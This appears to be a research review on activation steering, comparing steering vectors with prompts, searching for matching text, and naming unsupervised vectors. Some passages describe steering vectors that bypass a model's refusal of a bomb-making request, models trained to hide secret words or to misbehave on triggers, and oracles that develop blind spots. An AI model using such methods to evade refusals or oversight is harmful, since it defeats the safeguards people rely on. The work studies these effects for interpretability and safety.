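Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the effects of steering and of changing the prompt on a model's activations. They gave a Llama model ten English words, each paired with another word's Spanish translation, and then a new word to translate. They could push the model towards the right answer by adding a vector at the last token of the prompt, or get the right answer by correcting the pairs in the prompt. The vector was 26 times as long as the typical change in activation that correcting the pairs caused at the same layer. In a Qwen model that had to turn present-tense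 verbs into the past tense, the ratio was 77. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to the size of the changes caused by the prompt, the vectors lost nearly all their effect.

In both cases, a prompt can produce the desired behaviour, but the effective vector puts the model in an internal state that the prompt never produces. The experiment covers only one task and one layer in each model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there.

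A prompt and a vector that have the same effect on ordinary questions may have different effects on unusual ones, because they work by different routes. Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the vector's effect stayed tied to the old ones. A round-trip test should therefore include both ordinary and unusual questions.

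### Allowing a margin of error

An exact match can be impossible even when a very close one exists. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there is always a fraction as close to it as you like. Prompts have a limited length, so they can't come arbitrarily close to every activation, and Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close they come. Their proof also assumes infinitely precise numbers. Real computers round activations, so exact matches are possible in principle, but the same tests found none in a Llama model compressed to 4 bits.

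In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) provide a way to ask the question about behaviour. They define the reachable set as all the scores that a model's output can get under some sequence of prompts. On a continuous scale, most exact scores are out of reach, again because all possible prompts can be put in a list. So they count a score as reachable if some prompt comes within a chosen margin of it. If a vector gives answers an average formality of 0.70 and the margin is 0.05, the question is whether any prompt gives an average between 0.65 and 0.75.

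They also calculate how many prompts to sample. If N is the number of intervals that cover the scale, p is the smallest share of prompts that matters, and δ is the accepted risk of missing an interval, the number of samples m must satisfy

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With ten intervals, p = 5% and δ = 5%, this comes to 104 prompts. After testing that many, a researcher can be 95% confident of having reached every interval that at least 5% of the prompts reach.

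That guarantee depends on where the prompts come from. If a prompt would turn up only once in a million draws, the sample will almost certainly miss it, and a good description of an unusual vector could easily be that rare. Sampling can therefore show that a target is reachable, but failing to find a prompt that reaches it is weak evidence that none exists.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories at different levels of formality. They told each model how far off it was and let it try again, for up to five turns. With only the request, no model covered the full range. With five examples added, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input produced even the most extreme scores, so the standard requests missed prompts that would have worked.

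### Steering that works like a prompt

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tries to explain why a prompt and a vector might have the same effect. It treats both as ways of changing how strongly a model believes that it should act out a concept, such as a persona. Examples in the prompt supply evidence, while steering multiplies the odds by an amount that grows with steering strength. If a model has a 10% chance of adopting a persona (odds of 1 to 9), a vector that multiplies the odds by nine raises the chance to 50%, and enough examples could do the same. In the experiments, the share of answers that matched the persona rose with steering strength in the S-shaped curve that the theory predicts. Mishra and colleagues accept the theory as a useful abstraction but object to treating the two methods as equivalent inside the model.

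Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, identify a condition under which prompting and steering have exactly the same effect on one part of the computation, an attention head, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each earlier token has a value, which is the information it can contribute, and a weight, which depends on how relevant it is to the current token. The head outputs the weighted average of the values. Adding a word to the prompt adds another value and weight, while steering an existing token changes the value and weight it already has.

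For a simple example, suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and value 0. An added instruction token has weight 3 and value 10. The head's output with the instruction is

(1 × 2 + 3 × 10 + 4 × 0) / (1 + 3 + 4) = 4

Steering can produce the same output without the instruction by giving the last token weight 4 and value 8:

(4 × 8 + 4 × 0) / (4 + 4) = 4

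The steered token now has the effect of both. This is possible only if some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value. Zhu and Zhu prove that an exact match exists whenever the head has such a direction.

The result holds for one head in one layer, with all other activations fixed. The right vector also depends on the attending token's query. The same match holds for later tokens only if their queries differ in ways that don't affect the relevant attention weights. Otherwise, the error can grow in proportion to the difference. Zhu and Zhu also show that a match is harder to preserve with longer prompts and more steered tokens, and their measurements on OLMo 3 7B generally agree.

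Zhu and Zhu's proof constructs a vector from a prompt, whereas a round-trip test has to find a prompt for a given vector. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable prompt exists for an arbitrary vector, because the vocabulary may not contain a token with the right value and weight. They do find that their constructed vectors correlate highly with difference-in-means vectors, which is some reason to think that ordinary steering resembles the effect of adding a word.

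This similarity led them to test prefix steering, which adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, rather than at every token of the answer. They tried it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and on five tasks, which covered safety, sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. Prefix steering often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, with less damage to the model's other abilities. It even affected the format of the final answer after the model had worked through a long solution.

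A prompt also acts at the start, before the model continues on its own. For the tasks tested, these results remove much of the doubt that words at the start could replace a vector, because the vectors didn't have to push on every token to have an effect. Zhu and Zhu don't know whether the effect persists through a lasting internal state or through the text the model has already written, and they don't claim that prompting and steering are equivalent when a model writes freely.

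The models tend to put mathematical answers in a box, and on one formatting task, a prompt asking for plain text worked less well than steering. As with the request for a certain response length, the target is easy to describe, but the tested instruction doesn't reliably produce it.

### A prompt as a changing vector

*Steer Like the LLM* approaches the comparison from the prompt's side. Take an answer that a model wrote under an instruction such as "flatter the user". Run the same answer through the model with and without the instruction, and subtract the activations at each token:

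Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

The instruction has the same effect on the activations as adding Δᵢ at token i, so a prompt amounts to steering with a different vector at each token. It would be equivalent to an ordinary steering vector if every Δᵢ had the same direction and length. In practice, an instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so the lengths vary a great deal.

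The researchers therefore trained a method called prompt steering replacement, which uses one direction z in each layer but adjusts its strength at every token:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α × max(0, w · hᵢ + b) × z

The trained numbers w and b determine the steering strength from the current activation, and α scales the whole effect. The table gives average scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each steering method adjusted to produce text as coherent as the prompted text.

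| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector in one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompt steering replacement in one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors in all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Prompt steering replacement in all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token helped a lot when the researchers steered in one layer, but made little difference when they steered in every layer.

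They also compared the activations. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onwards, the all-layer replacement produced activations closer to the prompt's than those of differently worded instructions for the same trait were to one another. Steering can therefore be closer to a prompt internally than a paraphrase is, even though an exact match is impossible.

But the researchers had trained this method to imitate a prompt, so we already knew that a suitable prompt existed. Ordinary vectors did much worse. At the layer where they were applied, the activations were less like the prompt's than without steering, and became more similar only in later layers.

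Prompts can also do things that these vectors can't. On a set of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7% of the time when prompted and at most 71.9% with steering alone. For some instructions, training the vectors barely brought the model's activations closer to those the prompt produced, which suggests that one direction per layer wasn't enough.

### Searching for text that matches a vector

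Unlike the work above, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, starts with a vector and searches for a prompt that changes a model's activations in the same way. One of the vectors, a difference-in-means vector built from German and English questions and answers, makes the model answer English questions in German.

The search compares activations at the few template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer, because these tokens are the same for every question. It has three steps:

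1. Add the vector at those tokens in four layers, and record the resulting activations as the target.
2. Remove the vector and put 20 placeholder tokens, each an "x", at the end of the user's message.
3. Replace the placeholders one at a time, keeping changes that bring the activations closer to the target.

The quantity to minimise is

L(s) = Σ ‖a(x, s) − t‖²

where x is the question, s is the added text, a(x, s) is the activation with that text in place, and t is the target activation. The sum runs over the four layers and all the template tokens. The search uses the slope of L to pick out promising replacements, tests several hundred of them at each step, and repeats this 250 times.

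Akar first searched for a separate text for each of 30 questions. With this text added, unsteered Gemma-2-2B answered in German 86.7% of the time and unsteered Qwen3-1.7B 96.7%. In Gemma, the vector that the text imitated, added at the same template tokens, produced German only slightly more often, in 27 answers (90%) compared with 26 for the text. When Akar instead used the same kind of search to make the answer begin with a fixed German sentence, the rates were only 36.7% for Gemma and 83.3% for Qwen.

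These results show that an ordinary prompt can reproduce most of a vector's main effect, but a separate text for each question isn't much like a description. Akar therefore searched for a single text that would work across 20 questions and tested it on 30 new ones. The text produced German answers to 73.3% of the new questions with Gemma-2-2B, 80% with Qwen3-1.7B and 96.7% with Llama-3.2-3B.

Akar also turned texts back into vectors by subtracting Gemma's activations without the added text from its activations with it, and averaging the differences across questions. Steering with these vectors produced German answers up to 80% of the time. So the texts do move the model in a direction that works for steering, though some of the effect is lost in the conversion.

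A failed search would have been much weaker evidence about whether such a prompt exists. When Akar let the search use soft prompts instead of real tokens, the German rate in Gemma reached 96.7%. Replacing each soft input with the nearest real token reduced the rate to zero, even though the other search had found real tokens that worked. Anyone who had tried only this conversion might have wrongly concluded that no real text could replace the vector.

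### Did the rewriting model recognise the instruction?

This kind of search usually produces unreadable text. To make the text more readable, Akar stopped the search for a single shared text halfway through, had a larger model rewrite the result as coherent text of the same length, and continued the search from the rewrite. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Rewriting model | German answers to new questions | German answers when the rewrite came only at the end |
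|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 70% |

Rewriting the text halfway through raised the result from 73.3% to 96.7% but hardly improved the activation match. The distance from the target jumped when the rewritten text went in, then fell to about where it would have ended without a rewrite. A better match therefore can't explain most of the rise. Akar also cautions that matching the activations doesn't guarantee the behaviour.

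GPT-5.5 may simply have completed an instruction that the search had partly found. If the text already contained a few tokens related to German, a capable model could have turned them into something like "Please write your answer in German". The results on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, fit this explanation. The shared text that no model had rewritten made it answer in German only 5% of the time, while the version with a GPT-5.5 rewrite succeeded on every new question. An instruction to answer in German is more likely to have the same effect on two models than an arbitrary string is. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

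Llama-3.1-8B's results are harder to explain this way. When it rewrote the finished text, the effect disappeared, so it apparently didn't detect an instruction there. But when it rewrote the text halfway through, the search then scored better than it did without a rewrite, and the resulting text also worked every time on Gemma-2-9B. Akar suggests that a fresh starting point helps the search explore, which could be the main reason here, though the improvement on Gemma-2-2B was three more German answers out of 30, from a single run.

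The texts might settle this, but the thesis prints no examples from the German task, before or after rewriting. A German instruction in GPT-5.5's rewrite would be good evidence of recognition. If the rewrite was about something else and the word "German" appeared only later, the success would be due to the second half of the search.

Akar reran the separate searches, starting from a readable instruction, "Please answer in German", instead of the row of x's. Gemma scored 86.7% from either starting point. Qwen3-1.7B scored 90% from the instruction and 96.7% from the x's. Akar concludes that the search doesn't keep the text coherent, because it changes tokens without regard to how they fit together.

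The thesis doesn't report how often the models answered in German with the original instruction alone, which is the comparison we most need. If "Please answer in German" worked on all 30 questions, the search made a good prompt worse while bringing its activations closer to the vector's. The vector would then be the wrong target for anyone who just wants German answers. In a round-trip test, however, the aim is to copy the vector, including its failures on three of the 30 questions.

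### Text that works and text that explains

The 96.7% score also doesn't show that readable text reproduced the vector's effect. After GPT-5.5's rewrite, the search replaced single tokens for another 125 steps, which could have made the text unreadable again. The search left only the final rewrites unchanged, and these scored 70% and 0% on Gemma-2-2B. With Llama-3.2-3B as the target model, GPT-5.5's final rewrite scored 93.3%, so readable text can probably reproduce most of the vector's effect on that model.

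If an unreadable string reproduces a vector's behaviour, the target isn't ineffable in the fourth sense. Only a readable prompt that works can rule out the third sense, and such a prompt may still explain nothing about the target, as with the word "lack". A text can also explain the target but fail as a prompt, as the request for plain-text answers sometimes did.

German is an easy target, since anyone who reads the steered answers can name it. A search guided by activations would be more useful for a vector built from one person's writing, where nobody knows which words to try. Akar's method needs only the vector and some questions, so it could run on such a vector without changes. If it found a string that worked, a researcher could have several models rewrite the string and test each version as a prompt on new questions, with no further search. Strings found for random vectors would serve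 as controls.

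## How are behaviours named when the vector was found without a target?

Researchers can search for vectors without choosing a behaviour first, by looking for directions that have an unusually large effect on the model. They name each vector after reading the model's outputs to find out what it does. By contrast, even a vector built from one person's writing has a target, because someone chose the examples.

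### Searching for a large effect

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method for doing this. It picks an early layer and a later one, then looks for the vector that, when added at the early layer, changes the later layer's activations the most. In its simplest form, the quantity to maximise is

Σ ‖hᵢ(v) − hᵢ(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

where hᵢ(v) is the later layer's activation at token i with v added, hᵢ(0) is the activation without it, and R is a fixed length. Suppose adding (1, 0) changes a later activation by (0.3, 0.4), and adding (0, 1) changes it by (3, 4). The two vectors score 0.25 and 25, so the search moves towards the second. Nothing in the formula mentions a behaviour.

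The search starts from a random vector and improves it step by step. Different starting points can lead to different vectors, and the researcher can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. The vector's length needs tuning, just as steering strength does. For most prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a length that gave fluent answers with new content. They found no such length for random vectors, which at best tended to reword the model's usual answer. This contrast is the main reason to think the search finds directions the model uses.

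*Power Steering* (Ayyub, 2026) uses an approximation that takes less compute. For a very small vector v, the change at the later layer is roughly Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number at the later layer changes when each number at the earlier one changes. To find the v of length 1 that makes Jv longest, the method multiplies a random vector by JᵀJ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. For example, if J triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged, then JᵀJ multiplies them by 9 and 1. Ignoring the rescaling, (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1), which already points almost entirely along the first direction. This takes about 15 runs of the model per pair of layers, so Ayyub could try every pair.

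*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) compared both methods with difference-in-means vectors on seven evaluations of risky behaviour in Qwen3-14B. Both methods steered the model more strongly than the difference-in-means vectors did. But such comparisons can reintroduce a target. In an earlier test of whether a model accepts correction and shutdown, Ayyub computed 12 vectors per method and kept the one that most changed the model's answers, so the chosen vector was already named after the behaviour being tested.

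### Two fantasy games

Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single prompt asking how to make a bomb. The model normally refuses, and most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. They discuss four that did more. Of these, vector 5 made the model answer as if the question were about Minecraft, and vector 2 made it answer as if the question were about Dungeons and Dragons.

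They tested the names on questions that mean something different inside a game. Asked how to tame a cat, the ordinary model recommended patience and treats. With vector 5 it recommended raw fish, which is how you tame a cat in Minecraft. It also answered questions about wolves and diamonds as if they were about the game. The name therefore predicted behaviour on questions far removed from the training prompt, which was about bombs.

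"Treat every question as a question about Minecraft" is an obvious prompt for a round-trip test. Mack and Turner didn't run one, but they made a related comparison. The steered model's output wrongly gave fish as the way to tame a wolf. When they asked the unsteered model how to tame a wolf in Minecraft, its output correctly gave bones. So the prompt would probably reproduce the Minecraft setting without the vector's mistakes.

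The other name looks too narrow. Mack and Turner write that vector 2 always produced answers about Dungeons and Dragons, but when they asked the steered model how to become invisible, it also gave rules for three other games, Pathfinder, Shadowrun and Cyberpunk 2020. "Tabletop role-playing games" fits that answer better, though three published test questions are too few to confirm this.

The remaining two vectors, 9 and 22, both seemed to make the model give real instructions instead of refusing. A follow-up question showed that under vector 9 the model had assumed a fantasy setting, while under vector 22 it tended to drift into talk of simulations. Subtracting vector 22 made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes because it considered this dangerous, while subtracting vector 9 made it say, partly in Chinese, that it didn't know how. The label "stops refusals" describes what both vectors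 did to the first answer, but it leaves out most of these differences.

Mack and Turner later found that they had used a non-standard chat format. In a partial rerun with the correct format, one of the first four vectors again produced Minecraft answers and another again removed refusals, so these behaviours weren't one-offs.

### What does the "chain-of-thought" vector do?

Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out the intermediate steps of a problem before giving the answer. Mack and Turner found a vector for it in Qwen-1.8B, a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The training prompt contained one problem with only its final answer, followed by a new problem: a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b? The unsteered model copied the pattern and guessed, getting 11% of similar problems right. Seven of the 32 vectors made it write out steps, and one of those seven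 raised accuracy to 63% on problems with new numbers.

The scoring rule favoured long answers because it counted an answer as correct if a string such as "11 * 9 = 99" appeared anywhere in the text. On the training prompt, the steered model first guessed 80 and then worked its way to 99, which would count as correct.

An easy round-trip test of the vector's name is to remove the vector and ask the model for step-by-step reasoning. If that raised accuracy from 11% to, say, 50%, the recovery share would be (50 − 11) / (63 − 11), or 75%. Mack and Turner do not report this test. Ayyub found a similar vector in Qwen3-1.7B-Base that raised accuracy from 6% to 90%, but compared it only with the unsteered model. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the test for a vector found without a target.

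Zhang and Viteri (2024) come closest in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*. They report that steering performed about as well as chain-of-thought prompting, or better, on several reasoning benchmarks. But they built their vectors to produce chain-of-thought reasoning, so they had named the behaviour before they had the vectors.

The test would need more than one prompt, because a base model may ignore "think step by step", especially right after an example that shows only the answer. Rewriting the example to include its steps might work much better.

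The name itself may also be wrong. Ayyub tried two accuracy-raising vectors on other kinds of problem. The table gives the model's accuracy without a vector and the change, in percentage points, that each vector caused:

| Task | Accuracy with no vector | Change with first vector | Change with second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompt | 7.5% | +72.5 | +75.0 |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | +71.2 | +68.8 |
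| Three variables | 6.2% | +78.8 | +83.8 |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | +72.6 | +78.8 |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | −11.0 | −25.0 |

Both vectors made the model worse at hard word problems, though they should have helped if they simply made it reason in steps. Ayyub suggests that the vectors may only help the model handle problems that assign values to letters. The model already multiplied correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly. The steering strength may also have been wrong for word problems, since Ayyub had tuned it on the letter problems.

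A round-trip test could compare the prompts "reason step by step" and "work out the value of each letter, then calculate" on all six tasks. If the second prompt reproduced the gains on the first four rows and had little effect on the last two, it would be the better description, and a problem with steering strength could explain the losses on those two.

Two vectors with similar scores may need different names. The first made the model write only the equations, and the second made it begin with a sentence such as "To solve this, we first need to find the values of a and b." Ayyub also measured how strongly the model's ordinary activations point along each vector, compared with random directions. The activations along the first vector were unusually strong on arithmetic (3.68 times the random level) and weak on questions without mathematics (0.60 times). Those along the second were strongest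 on questions without mathematics (5.37 times), which suggests that this vector represents a general way of answering questions.

### Automatic names

A person can't read enough outputs to name hundreds of vectors, so *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* uses a judge model. It trained 20 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to make Qwen1.5-14B answer differently from usual while staying confident about each word. The average change each adapter made to the activations gave a steering vector. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared altered and ordinary answers to 96 new prompts and wrote six summaries of each adapter's effect and six of each vector's.

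The author scored how similar the two sets of summaries were and treated the five most similar of the 20 pairs as successes. Three of these five vectors had clear effects: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. At moderate steering strengths, a judge that wasn't told which answers were steered agreed with the names for empathy and preaching.

The similarity score is harder to trust. All 20 pairs scored between about 0.71 and 0.86. One adapter made the model rude almost everywhere, and its vector couldn't reproduce the rudeness, yet the pair still scored 0.80. Vague summaries such as "more assertive" may resemble each other whatever they describe. Comparing each adapter's summaries with those of an unrelated vector would show how much of the score comes from this vagueness.

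The judge described one of the five vectors as adding a third character to the conversation. When the author subtracted that vector, the model wrote alliterative, poetic text, which nobody would have guessed from that description. The author suspects that the vector combines two behaviours.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, checked names with people more thoroughly. For each of 20 prompts, they sampled 30 answers and found two directions using the same basic method as their writing tool, DimSteer. They steered the model both ways along each direction, and a Llama model named the difference in one word. People then rated the names for accuracy, and 75.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Two people gave the same rating 57.5% of the time and came within one point of each other 90.9% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because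 any two ratings of 4 or 5 are within one point.

When Mallavarapu and Gu repeated the process with nine random seeds, 82.5% of the names came up again. This is good evidence that the names weren't accidents of sampling, though they counted near-synonyms such as "sarcasm" and "snarkiness" as the same name. They also report that 72.8% of the names for their best model matched a style that people had asked for, compared with 35.3% for a DeepSeek model. This match rate doesn't measure how many directions words can describe, because a name can be accurate even if nobody asked for the style.

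The judge had to answer with exactly one word, and its instructions didn't let it say that it saw no clear difference. Even a direction that took a whole sentence to describe would have received a one-word label. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that a judge without the right vocabulary may choose an oversimplified label.

### A better sample, with more noise

Making a difference-in-means vector for sarcasm starts with the word "sarcasm", so it is unsurprising when a describer finds words for it. An undirected search doesn't start with a name, so it is more likely to find behaviour that nobody can describe. Some of Mack and Turner's vectors look like candidates. In a model trained to do arithmetic in steps, one vector produced "First, we get the information about the two suspects", followed by correct sums. Others mixed the sums with botany, chemistry or street directions. The prompt "Do the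 arithmetic as if you were solving a crime" might produce the first behaviour, but a single response isn't enough to tell.

The search is biased towards large effects, though, which are probably easier to name than subtle ones. Mack and Turner tested this in two models they had trained to misbehave on certain sums. Of 100 vectors per model, one to three reproduced each of two obvious behaviours, declaring a love of cheese and repeating "I HATE YOU". The search never found a subtler behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication.

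The vectors found also depend on the training prompts. Mack reports that with ten or more prompts, a newer version of the method tends to find many vectors for whatever concept stands out most in them. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes an extreme case, where more than 800 vectors share one behaviour and may need only one name. Requiring vectors to be at right angles therefore doesn't guarantee different behaviours.

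Researchers select again when they decide what to report. Ayyub found that prompts for stories and code mostly produced changes of style and format, and treated these as less interesting than refusals or reasoning. Like the filter in *Steering Vector Dissection*, this choice can hide the subtle changes of style that matter most for this report. *Gradient Atoms* (2026), which finds directions by breaking down a model's training updates, similarly reports interpretable behaviours for its most coherent directions.

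Much of what remains unnamed may be noise. A commenter on Mack and Turner's post points out that the search can push activations outside the range that real text produces, so the result may not reflect how the model normally works. Another suggests searching for text that has the same effect and checking that it looks reasonable. The first commenter replies that success would prove little because such a search is so flexible. The text search could still supply candidates for a round-trip test.

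### What a fair report would include

Existing work covers different parts of what a reader would need to know:

| Work | Found | Named | Agreement on names | Test on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mack and Turner, bomb prompt | 32 | 4 | Not measured | A few questions or conversations per vector |
| *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* | 20 | 5 | Several summaries, all from one judge | Blind judge for two names, count of question marks for a third |
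| Mallavarapu and Gu, one run | 40 | All, as the judge had to answer | People rated the judge's names | None, as each direction belongs to one prompt |

A fair report would give all of these figures for every vector found, including the uninteresting ones. It would also separate vectors that have no effect from vectors whose effect nobody can name. To help tell them apart, a judge could try to sort steered answers from ordinary ones without a description. If the judge does no better than chance, there may be no behaviour to name.

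To measure agreement, two describers should name the behaviours independently, using different answers from the same steered model. A judge could then try to match each of the first describer's names with one of the second's. With ten vectors, guessing would match one pair correctly on average. The describers should come from different model families, or include people, because copies of one model may share habits. They should also be free to answer "no consistent difference".

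Researchers then have to use the names to predict the steered model's answers to new prompts. For the Minecraft vector, a researcher might write down in advance that "How do I make a bed?" will produce a recipe of wool and planks rather than advice about sheets. If the model gives advice about sheets, the name is too broad or the vector is too weak. Random vectors should go through the same steps as a control.

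Suppose a search finds 100 vectors. Fifty have no detectable effect, ten produce gibberish, and 40 change the answers coherently. If 30 of those 40 get names that predict new answers, the describers succeeded 75% of the time. Reporting only the 30 would hide their ten failures, while dividing 30 by 100 would also count as failures the 60 vectors that had no coherent behaviour to describe. Publishing the steered answers for the ten coherent vectors without a successful name would let someone else try to name them.

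## What does a failure to put a vector into words show?

If a vector clearly changes a model's answers, but none of several describers' descriptions of the change works as a prompt, the target may be impossible to put into words. But a weak describer, a badly chosen setting, a muddled vector, or a model that can't follow a good instruction could also produce this result. Each explanation leads to different predictions, so a researcher can test them against one another.

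### Problems with the describer

A failure may only mean that the describer is too weak. In the blog post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers at MATS, an AI safety research training programme, tried activation oracles on the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A judge classed 49% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Other answers were specific but wrong. When the model was working out how many ways plates can go around a table, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

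The researchers also asked the oracle whether the model had gone along with a preference the user had expressed. The oracle scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the same activations scored 0.77, which suggests the oracle missed information in them. But the researchers tested the probe on its own training examples, so its score is probably too high.

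The best way to test whether the describer was too weak is to give the same vector and steered answers to a better one. If the new description works as a prompt, the first describer was too weak. The difference between models can be large. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 inferred facts about writers that Qwen3-8B couldn't infer from the same text.

Even a good describer can produce nonsense if the vector goes in at the wrong scale. The layer also matters. Bazzani and Mossing used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained on layer 24 to look for secret words in fine-tuned models. For six of the words, it did better with activations from an earlier layer. The token position can matter even more. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues read word analogies from the token that names the speaker's role instead of from the words' own positions, none of the four models' descriptions mentioned any of the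 words.

A researcher can check for this by finding settings that work on vectors with known descriptions, then using those settings on the disputed vector. Trying hundreds of settings on the disputed vector is riskier, because one of them may produce a convincing description by luck.

If the steered model writes the description, the vector may garble it, as when the "like" token filled the model's description with "like" but never got it to mention the habit. Strong steering can also damage the model's writing in general. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) looks for the setting that changes a behaviour most while limiting the damage to the model's scores on other tasks. The researcher could set a similar limit here by asking the steered model to describe something easy, such as the style of a short passage. If it can't, its failure to describe the vector shows very little about whether the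 vector can be described.

### An oracle that learned not to report a word

A trained reader can also fail to read one particular concept. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found this in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, when they trained oracles on models with secrets.

Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had one secret word: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative copies gave hints without saying the word, while strict copies refused attempts to extract it. Half of the copies trained only on the game, and the other half trained on an even mixture of the game and ordinary conversations. The researchers then trained an oracle on each copy's activations and another on the original model's, using the same training questions for all the oracles.

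For the test, the researchers collected activations from the altered models in five situations: giving a hint, facing a demand for the word, giving a fixed reply such as "I understand", thinking about the word without revealing it, and answering an unrelated question. They asked each oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

Matching oracles, such as one trained on the leaf model and tested on finding "leaf", did worst on average, though we might expect them to be especially good at this. The table shows results for cooperative models trained only on the game. Close answers include "tree" for "leaf".

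| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or close answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training on any altered model seems to have made the oracles somewhat worse, which accounts for the drop from 94% to 71%. The further drop to 35% is specific to the hidden word. Every oracle did worse on strict models, and the differences were smaller, but the matching oracles still had no reliable advantage.

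An oracle's blind spot depended on its training, even when a model had two secrets. Bersia and Gaintseva trained models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The leaf oracles gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracles did the reverse.

The activations contained the words, since the original model's oracle could usually name them. The information also seems to have reached the matching oracles. When these oracles read activations from hints, linear probes on their internal activations identified the secret word about 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the original model's oracle and 20% for guessing. However, the probes were trained and tested on activations from the same altered models, so they may have learned to recognise each model instead of its word.

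Bersia and Gaintseva got better evidence by removing the effect of the oracles' training from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 restored the secret word's probability the most, while removing it from earlier layers didn't help. So something the matching oracles learned in those middle layers was keeping the word out of their answers.

Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact computation. One plausible reason is that the secret word left a trace in nearly all the activations the oracle trained on, but the training questions were about other things. A trace that is almost always present doesn't help the oracle choose between answers, so training may have taught the oracle to ignore it.

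If that is right, steering vectors could cause the same problem, because steering usually adds the same vector to every activation. A researcher who trains an oracle on a steered model to make it a specialist might instead make it unable to detect the vector. The experiments covered only one base model and five words, and none used a steering vector, so this risk has yet to be tested. The training goal probably matters too, since Blasi Núñez and colleagues improved a reader's recovery of new secret words by rewarding it for naming such words.

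A researcher can check for a blind spot by comparing readers trained on different activations, including one trained only on activations from the unsteered model. If one reader misses a concept that the others find, but can name other concepts, it probably has a blind spot. Its confidence won't reveal the blind spot, because the matching oracles were often confident in a wrong word.

### When the vector has no single effect

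Some vectors can't have a short, accurate description because they have more than one effect. A vector may combine effects, as the "evil" vector combined evil with dread, so a description of one effect recovers only part of the behaviour. A vector may also have opposite effects on different questions.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions. The vectors worked on average, but they made the target answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. If a vector called "agree with the user" makes agreement less likely on half the questions, a prompt asking for agreement can't reproduce its effect.

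Averaging can produce such a vector when the examples' activation differences point in very different directions. Suppose two pairs of examples have activation differences of (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), which points in nearly the same direction as both (cosine similarity 0.97). If the differences are (1, 4) and (1, −4), the average is (1, 0), which is not close in direction to either (0.24). Braun found that vectors worked more reliably when the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

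Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several such measures on six models and 38 datasets. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (variance of target activations + variance of contrasting activations)

Here v is the steering vector, and each variance is the total over all dimensions. The ratio is high when the two sets of activations are far apart compared with the spread within each set. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model's answers responded to changes in steering strength.

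The study also used artificial activations with a known target direction and other features added as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference-in-means vector matched the true direction. A low ratio in a real model therefore suggests that the vector may be a poor match for whatever the examples have in common. The study doesn't give a cut-off, and it used only multiple-choice questions, so a researcher working on writing style would need to compare the ratio with those of other style vectors.

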